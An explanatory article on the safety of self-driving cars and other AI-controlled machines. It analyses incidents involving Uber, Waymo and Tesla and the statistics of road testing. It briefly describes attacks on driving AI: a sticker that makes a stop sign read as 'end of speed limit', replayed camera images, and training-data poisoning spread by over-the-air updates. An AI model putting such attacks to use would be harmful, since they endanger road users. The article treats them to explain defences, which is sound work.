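# Safety and security requirements for self-driving vehicles and other machines controlled by AI

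## What is an AI-controlled physical machine, and why do its errors need special care?

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes on public roads with little or no help from a person. It is a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software reads sensors and moves physical parts in a continuous loop. Other examples are aircraft autopilots and insulin pumps that adjust their own dose. Such machines have existed for decades, but much of a driverless car runs on a newer kind of software, neural networks, which learn their behaviour from very large collections of examples instead of following rules that people wrote out. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a report on the safety of automated driving, calls machines that perceive, reason and learn "cognitive" cyber-physical systems. Its examples include medical devices, trains, delivery drones and robots.

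Most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, because so many of them already operate among the public. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Engineers face much the same problem with all these machines, which is to prevent harmful movements caused by the machine's own errors or by someone's interference.

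### One pass through the control loop

Software controls a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h along a street of parked vehicles. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) divides that software's work into processing raw sensor data, perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control.

Cameras record colour and shape, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Perception software uses these readings to detect what is in the scene, in this example a delivery van at the kerb, a cyclist, and a pedestrian whose head and shoulders are visible at the van's front corner. Localisation works out where the car is, often by using a detailed stored map. Prediction estimates how the things around the car will move. Here, the cyclist will probably keep straight on, and the pedestrian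 may step into the lane within two seconds. Planning produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed for each point along it. In this case, the trajectory slows the car and leaves more room beside the van. Control converts the trajectory into commands for brake pressure and steering angle. Engineers use the term "control action" for a command that changes what the machine physically does. The whole cycle takes a fraction of a second, then repeats with new readings from the car's new position.

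Because the cycle repeats, a misreading that lasts for a single pass often does no harm, since the next pass corrects it. A misreading that persists makes the car's situation steadily worse, because each wrong command changes the position and speed from which the next one starts. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, so if it fails to detect the pedestrian for half a second, it has seven metres less in which to brake. In an interview for *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov discussed this same case, an object that appears from behind a parked car, and said that "milliseconds really matter."

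Where the neural networks sit in this loop depends on the design. In a modular design, each step has its own program, and engineers decide what passes from one to the next, such as a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. Older driverless cars used separate networks to find pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, with a good deal of hand-written code around them. Modules are comparatively easy to test because engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the perception software listed it. But programmers have to decide in advance what matters. Tesla dropped its modular code, which its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference had been much easier to debug, but he said that "codifying human values was really difficult".

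An end-to-end design, in its pure form, replaces the chain with one network that turns camera images into steering commands. The label causes some confusion because, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out, "end-to-end" describes a way of training. An algorithm compares the system's final output with good driving and sends corrections backwards through every part of the network, whether the network is one block or several.

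Waymo's cars are an example of this mixture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and a slower vision-language model, trained on both images and text. The slower model supplies hints about what a scene means, such as that the car should turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane is physically clear. A third network, the decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Engineers train the whole system end to end, but it still outputs objects and road layout in a form that other software can inspect. Understanding AI's reporter suspects that the differences between Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve are smaller than any of them admits, and notes that Wayve's diagram of its supposedly single network contains a "safety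 expert sub-system".

To assess the safety of any of these designs, engineers need to know which of its outputs an outside check can examine. A network that converts pixels directly into a steering angle outputs only that angle. If it also reports a pedestrian twelve metres away, other software can compare the report with the steering.

### Who is driving, and where

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts cars into six levels according to what the human still does. At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, the system handles steering, speed or both while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the system also watches the road. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over. Level 4 needs no such person within limited conditions, and Level 5 needs none anywhere.

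A system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS). UN Regulation 171 (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) makes the same distinction between driver assistance and an ADS. Driver assistance supports the driver but does not replace them, and only an ADS may let the driver disengage from the driving task.

The "limited conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system's developers designed it to work. ISO (2022), the international standards body, includes the state of the system itself, such as how far its sensors can detect things. So a car can leave its ODD while staying on the same road, for example if fog sets in.

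When that happens, or when something fails, a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that reduces the risk when the trip cannot go on. Usually this means a stop in a suitable place, and what counts as suitable varies. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, has two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a low-speed town shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might do best to halt at once. (The UN's new rules for automated driving use the phrase "mitigated risk condition", as GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) records; the idea is closely related.)

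### A broken part, a weak part and an attacker

Safety engineers sort the causes of a harmful movement into separate fields, each with its own standard.

Suppose water gets into a connector and the forward camera freezes. The software keeps receiving the last good image, of an empty road, while the real road fills with traffic. Because something has broken, the risk falls under functional safety, which deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, including software bugs.

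A machine can also make a dangerous error when nothing has broken. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The camera and computer work, and the program runs as its developers built it, but it isn't good enough at telling signs from vehicles. Such errors fall under the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which covers both inadequate performance, as here, and gaps in the specification, such as a type of road sign it leaves out. ISO calls the circumstance that sets off the error a triggering condition. Developers can design around the triggering conditions they know about, but Burton and McDermid argue that some unknown ones will inevitably remain in machines this complex, and that the standard offers no guidance on how to decide quantitatively when few enough are left.

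The remaining cause is a person who wants the car to go wrong, and such an attack may take little effort. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which a sticker on a stop sign made a traffic-sign recognition system classify the sign as "end of speed limit". Defending against such attacks is part of cybersecurity, even though the attacker in this case needs only a sticker and no computer.

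The fields are formally distinct, and ISO's standard on SOTIF expressly excludes cybersecurity threats, but inside the car their problems can look the same. An attacker who gets into the vehicle's network and replays old camera images gives the planner the same data as the frozen camera did. The stickered sign reaches the planner as a confident wrong label from a working classifier, as would a sign with graffiti on it or one in low sun, and the label doesn't show whether anyone intended the mistake.

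That overlap is useful because a defence that reacts to the wrong label, or to the wrong movement that follows from it, can help whatever the cause. But the causes differ in how often they occur. For a broken part, engineers can work with a failure rate, and Ranjbar and colleagues list a target of one failure in a hundred million hours for the most critical functions in a car. No such rate applies to an attacker, who can choose the time and the junction and repeat the attack.

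### Why advice and action need different standards

A program that only gives advice, such as a chatbot that suggests a drug dose, can also kill if somebody follows its mistakes, but that person usually has time to doubt the answer or look it up. A self-driving car's output directly controls the car, without a person first deciding whether to act on it. Several arguments for stronger assurance start from this difference, and some are better than others. Each has to hold up against two objections, that human drivers also fail and that engineers can correct a software fault in every car at once, which nobody can do for human drivers.

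The most obvious argument for special care is that the harm is physical and often permanent. This alone is a weak answer to the first reply, because human drivers also do permanent harm, and on a huge scale. Severity justifies a demanding standard for any driver, but not a tougher one for the machine. The UN's new rules are roughly consistent with this view. UN News (2026) reported that they require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Waymo claims to have done far better, with its own figures showing a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes. The argument is stronger against the second reply, because an update that protects the next pedestrian can't help one the car has already hit.

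Control actions also have to happen too quickly for careful review. The machine probably reacts faster than a person, since it does not get tired or look at its phone. But the Joint Research Centre warns that at high speed a human driver may not be able to take back control in time when the AI cannot cope. Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so for now a large model cannot carefully check every command either. Any check on a control action therefore has to be automatic and finish within the same pass of the loop.

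With driver assistance, a human is supposed to catch the system's errors, but this safeguard is weak. ISO treats a driver falling asleep while using a Level 2 system as foreseeable misuse, and the Joint Research Centre's account of several crashes mentions drivers who may have relied too heavily on the automation. Still, the driver is the only safeguard that sees the road independently of the car's sensors. Without one, a Level 4 car has to detect its own failures from its own sensors, which is hardest when the sensors or the perception software have gone wrong. Staff at a remote centre can help a car stuck behind a road closure, but they cannot react in time when a pedestrian is half a second away.

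Copying is where the two replies have most force, and where I think the argument is most interesting, so some arithmetic is worthwhile.

If a fault occurs once in a million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than eighty years to encounter it. A fleet that covers two million miles a week would encounter it about twice a week, and Waymo reports driving "millions of miles a week". Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but every car with the same software makes the same mistake wherever the triggering condition occurs. The fleet's mileage also exposes the fault quickly, and one update can then remove it from every car, which is an advantage over human drivers. But someone first has to notice the fault, find its cause, retrain the network and test the result, and in the meantime the cars either keep driving with the fault or stop. Updates also give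 attackers a way in. The Joint Research Centre describes how an attacker could insert corrupted data into training to alter AI components, which over-the-air updates would then deliver on a large scale.

Finally, nobody can verify learned behaviour line by line. Conventional programs of this size contain undiscovered bugs as well, but an engineer can trace a wrong output to a particular instruction and change it. A network consists of a very large number of numerical weights, few of which correspond to anything that a person would recognise as a rule. Ranjbar and colleagues name the lack of formal guarantees, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, among the main obstacles to certifying such systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, put it more bluntly in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI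 models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". (He was arguing against competitors who rely on a single end-to-end network, so he has an interest in the point.)

No examiner can read a human driver's brain either, but a driving test of under an hour seems to work because examiners have long experience of how people who pass go on to drive. That experience does not apply to a network. A person who has learned to read stop signs will not mistake one for an end-of-speed-limit sign because of a sticker, but the Joint Research Centre's system did. Retraining the network to fix that error can also change its behaviour in situations unrelated to stop signs, so even a quick fix needs thorough testing before it goes out to every car.

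### What a reasonableness check is

Even if engineers cannot prove that the network will always propose a sensible movement, they can test each movement it proposes. A reasonableness check, which car engineers often call a plausibility check, tests whether a control action fits the situation, the machine's physical limits and the system's other conclusions. The check is made before or while the action takes effect. Waymo runs a separate layer of this general kind, which compares every proposed trajectory with physical constraints and traffic law.

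In the example of the stop sign with the sticker, a car approaches the junction at 40 km/h, the sign classifier returns "end of speed limit", and the planner proposes to accelerate. The check compares this proposal with information from elsewhere in the car. The stored map has a stop line 30 metres ahead, and the lidar has detected a lorry crossing from the left. Accelerating is inconsistent with both, so the check rejects the proposal and the car brakes for the line. The result would be the same whether the wrong label came from a sticker, a damaged camera or poor training. But if the map had no stop line and there were no lorry, the same check would let the car accelerate.

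## What has gone wrong on public roads?

In the example of the stickered stop sign, the dangerous command was to accelerate, but a car can do just as much harm by failing to brake. A method of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas teach, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers both. The analyst lists every control action a system can give and works out when each one would be dangerous. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

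- The system does not give it when the situation needs it. For example, a car does not brake for a person in its lane.
- The system gives it when it does harm, as when a car accelerates into a junction on a red light.
- The system gives it too early, too late or out of order. A car brakes for the person, but only once it is too close to stop.
- The system stops it too soon or applies it for too long. A car stops for the person and moves off while they are still crossing.

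These categories describe how a vehicle moved, not why. An accident can fit more than one, since a car that moves off too early has both ended a stop and begun to accelerate. The categories are still useful for sorting real cases, because a check has to look for different things in each.

### Tempe, 2018: the brakes that never came on

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's developmental automated driving system (ADS), and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling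 at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave the woman | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, several times in turn | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
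| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car's sensors tracked the woman all this time as she walked from the left towards the car's lane. The problem was how the software labelled her and predicted her path. It based its predictions on how objects with the same label usually move and on where the sensors had already detected her. But whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as stationary until it had collected a few more readings. When a label lasted long enough, the software assumed that she would travel along the left lane like other traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

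At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far into the lane for that to work, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The ADS then held back the brakes for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

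When the one-second delay ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from hitting the woman. The braking the system was permitted to use could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped without emergency braking if the software had predicted, when it first labelled the woman a bicycle, that she would keep walking. The car was then about 50 metres away. Under Uber's limits, the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, and a stop from that speed took about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained. The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Any lag in the brakes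 would have used up that margin, but the car would have hit her at a much lower speed.

In STPA's terms, the system did not brake hard when it needed to. Either of two checks could have caught the error. One would have compared the woman's successive positions regardless of how the system labeled her, since something that has crossed most of a road is not stationary. The other was Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which was already in the car, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radars could have interfered with each other and that the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, so the real figures might have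 been worse. Even so, a simpler system that did not depend on Uber's labels would probably have made a great difference.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. The operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But Uber had relied on the operator as its main safeguard in an emergency, after removing an automatic one. It later made Volvo's braking available alongside the ADS and changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes.

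### Stops that ended too soon

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped for school buses but did not stay stopped. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation that October after the media reported a case in Atlanta. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, puts Waymo's driving at two million miles a week, and NHTSA therefore thought other cases were likely.

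The fullest count comes from Austin's school district, which listed 19 incidents in a letter asking Waymo to stop driving while children are being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about the letter. By January 2026 the district knew of 20 incidents, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

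In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars, for reasons it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, which shows that changing one part of the software can make another, unchanged part dangerous.

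The cars had stopped or begun to stop for the bus but moved on too soon, so perception was not the main problem in these cases. A check could have used the same information to reject any command to move while the red lights were flashing or the stop arm was out, regardless of why the planner issued it. Waymo's remedy works in a similar way, because clearing the road for another vehicle no longer takes priority over staying stopped.

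Waymo reported 12 police citations and no collisions, and pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid people as they drove past. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* records the Austin district's description of a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. With a child that close, a car that relies on avoiding people after it has moved off has very little room for error.

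Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but more incidents followed. The Austin school district counted at least five after Waymo had assured it of a fix, although some of those cars may not yet have received the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, then passed it after a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. This failure differed from the one Waymo had described in the recall.

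On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the fix. The query covers nearly 3,000 cars, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA is still assessing whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The timing of the incidents is weaker evidence that the fix failed than it may seem, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year has passed since.

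In a crash on 8 May 2026, a Waymo car also stopped correctly at first. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's rather mocking account of Waymo's filing, reports that a police officer directing traffic waved the car to a halt. Other traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction seemed clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times gives the same outline more briefly.

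As in Tempe, when the readings changed, the software seems to have dropped something it had already established. A check could keep the officer's instruction in force until the officer signals again. It would also need a way to end the stop if the officer leaves, or the car could wait at the junction indefinitely.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down but drove in anyway, as Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away. A check would have needed less new information here than in any of the other cases, because the software already had a warning about the road and a plan to drive along it. A separate program would only have had to compare the two.

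The rule is hard to word because a car that stopped for any water that might be deep would stop at puddles, which is dangerous on a fast road with traffic behind. Waymo initially avoided this problem by restricting where and when its cars could drive if flooding on faster roads was likely. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall of 3,791 vehicles in May. That month it also paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

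### Driving into closed lanes

Waymo has had more trouble with regulators over closed freeway lanes than over any of the other cases. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that the car sped up with signs, lights and police in the distance.

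These cars kept driving at speed where doing so could cause harm. Which check would have caught this depends on what the software had detected, and Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) leaves that partly open. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software had detected the cones but the planner ranked another hazard above them, a check could have compared the path with the cones and rejected it. If the software had not recognised the zone at all, that check would have found nothing wrong, and the car would have needed the information from another source, such as a list of planned closures. Such a list would have suited Phoenix, where the closures were planned in advance.

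The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and dealt with both possibilities. Waymo made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. It also improved how the cars handle planned closures. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways and called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways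 after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026, Associated Press). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although it continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel. It told the press that the encounters on US 101 had involved no collisions or injuries.

Eight days after the ban, Waymo filed another recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes. According to AutoSpies, the filing lists eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, more than news reports had described. The June software therefore did not reliably keep the cars out of closed lanes. The Straits Times reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy. It is unclear from the available accounts whether the new incidents have the same cause as the earlier ones, so it is hard to tell which kind of check failed.

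### Tesla and the red lights

NHTSA's largest investigation of traffic violations concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of cars that ran red lights, changed into lanes against the direction of traffic or broke the law in other ways. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people. In six crashes the car had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

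When the software drives a car through a red light, it gives a command in a situation where that command is harmful. A check could compare the planned path with the stop line and the colour of the light, but it would work only if the software had read the light correctly. Some owners complained that the software misread the light, and others that the car did not stop fully at a red light, so there may be more than one fault. In every case, the driver was also supposed to act as a check. The crashes show that this human check failed at least some of the time, as it did in Tempe, though the reports do not describe what each driver was doing.

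A preliminary evaluation is an early stage, before NHTSA has decided whether the cars have a defect. A separate investigation of the same system, into crashes in glare, fog and dust, is further along. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it is now an engineering analysis, the agency's highest level of investigation, and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla's software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become poor and alert the driver, but in nine crashes, one of them fatal, it did not do so in time. Tesla updated this check, but analysis showed that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The check may be so difficult to get right because it relies on the same cameras it is supposed to assess.

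None of this is evidence about Tesla's Robotaxi service, which NHTSA is looking at separately. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency is reviewing a petition that accuses the cars of speeding in active school zones, and that it puts the fleet concerned at about 1,000 vehicles. The speeding claim is so far only an allegation.

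### Santa Monica: braking at once, but perhaps too fast beforehand

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), it happened during the morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries.

Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports the company's argument that an attentive human driver would have hit the child considerably harder. This may well be true, and if so, the case does not belong with the others, because perception worked, the brakes came on, and a check on the braking command would have found nothing to correct.

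It is still unclear whether the car should have been travelling at 17 mph. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. By Waymo's figures, a car that began braking at the same spot from about 16 mph would have stopped just as it reached the child. If the car made an error, it was in not slowing down before the child could be detected. A check that could catch this error would have to limit the car's speed according to what the parked vehicles might be hiding. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating, and they may conclude that the car made no error, because any driver would have to almost stop when passing parked cars to rule out every such collision.

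### Mechanisms, not rates

Case reports are good evidence of how a system fails. The NTSB's timeline of one well-documented crash is enough to establish that Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions. Waymo's recall reports are less independent because the company wrote them, but in them it admits faults that no outsider could have identified from a video.

Crash counts are poor evidence of how often a system fails. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded that year by 19 November. The figure does not show how far each company's cars drove or who caused the crashes. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, for example, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. A clean record on a route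 does not prove much either, since Uber's fleet had driven the one in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

The counts also depend on how incidents are recorded. The bus in Austin on 12 January had cameras that record passing vehicles, and a city without them would probably report fewer incidents, even with the same cars on its roads. In the low-visibility investigation, NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. A fair comparison must also include human drivers, who were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus in Austin that morning. Judging whether driverless cars do better or worse overall requires data on miles driven and comparable human crash rates, which can't be obtained from individual cases.

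The same caution applies to the checks that might have prevented these accidents. In hindsight, it is easy to design a rule that would have stopped the car in San Antonio or held it at the bus, but the cases do not show how often that rule would also stop a car with no reason to stop. Uber added its one-second delay, and Waymo its feature for clearing the way, to prevent needless or obstructive behaviour, and both led to cars that failed to stop, or to stay stopped, when they should have.

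## Can road testing show that a driverless vehicle is safe enough?

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, and because deaths are rare, measuring a death rate takes an enormous number of miles. A fleet that drives N miles without killing anyone may have been lucky, so its true death rate need not be zero. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of no deaths in N miles is e^(−rN). Statisticians usually rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this probability less than 5%. Since e^(−rN) equals 0.05 when rN is about 3, the highest rate they cannot rule out is about 3/N.

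*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, used this kind of calculation to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were safe. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering magazine's account of the report, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles. She and Kalra concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

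Even 275 million miles is an optimistic figure, because a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. They drove those miles as part of a taxi service, so they were already in public use before this evidence existed. Waymo still considers the mileage too low to assess deaths separately, and counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries.

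The distance needed also depends on which human rate the fleet has to match. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles. But this national rate includes country roads and freeways, and it counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts cars involved in fatal crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found 4,895 cars involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving on ordinary streets in Waymo's areas, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

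### Old miles and new software

The calculation assumes that one unchanging system drove all N miles. Waymo keeps replacing its software, and its safety figures combine the miles from every release. Waymo points out that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers have long combined different manufacturers' versions of automatic emergency braking in the same way. Combining miles is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the software now in the cars. For example, a release in August 2025 introduced a fault that made Waymo's cars drive away from stopped school buses. The more than 56 million miles Waymo had driven before that release could not have revealed the fault.

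If only the miles driven with the current release counted, no release would be in use long enough to be shown safe enough. At the pace of early 2026, the fleet covers about 50 million miles in three months. With no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Most updates leave much of the system unchanged, so miles driven with earlier releases are still some evidence of safety. How much depends on what the update changed, which engineers have to find out by testing it.

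### Waymo's record against human drivers

Less severe crashes happen more often, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show a difference in their rate. Waymo's researchers count its crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, divide them by its driverless miles, and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same places. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They sorted the crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo now applies the same method to all 271.3 million miles. This is the company's own research, although outsiders can download the data and match each crash to the federal reports.

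Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police.

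Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Their study, which they have submitted to a journal, took a different approach to minor crashes. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They kept 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars driving without a human, and compared those 64 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

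| Study and outcome | Driverless miles | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271.3 million | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Waymo: any injury | 271.3 million | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues: crashes a person would probably report | 50 million | 68% | 60% to 75% |
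| Teoh and colleagues: non-fatal injury | 50 million | 81% | 68% to 89% |

The intervals for Waymo are calculated from its crash counts and treat the human rate as exactly known, so they are somewhat too narrow. The largest reduction, in crashes that caused serious injury or death, is based on the fewest crashes. Waymo's figures imply three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even the lower end of that interval is a very large reduction.

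The IIHS study is the more independent of the two, but it too relies on mileage that Waymo supplied and on descriptions that the companies wrote. Its results by crash type are much less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes zero. The study included only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether the cars did better or worse than human drivers. Waymo's larger data set provides much stronger evidence, with nine cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65.

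Insurance claims can be used instead of police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re led two studies with Waymo that compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. In the first, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the second study, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference.

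### How much depends on the benchmark

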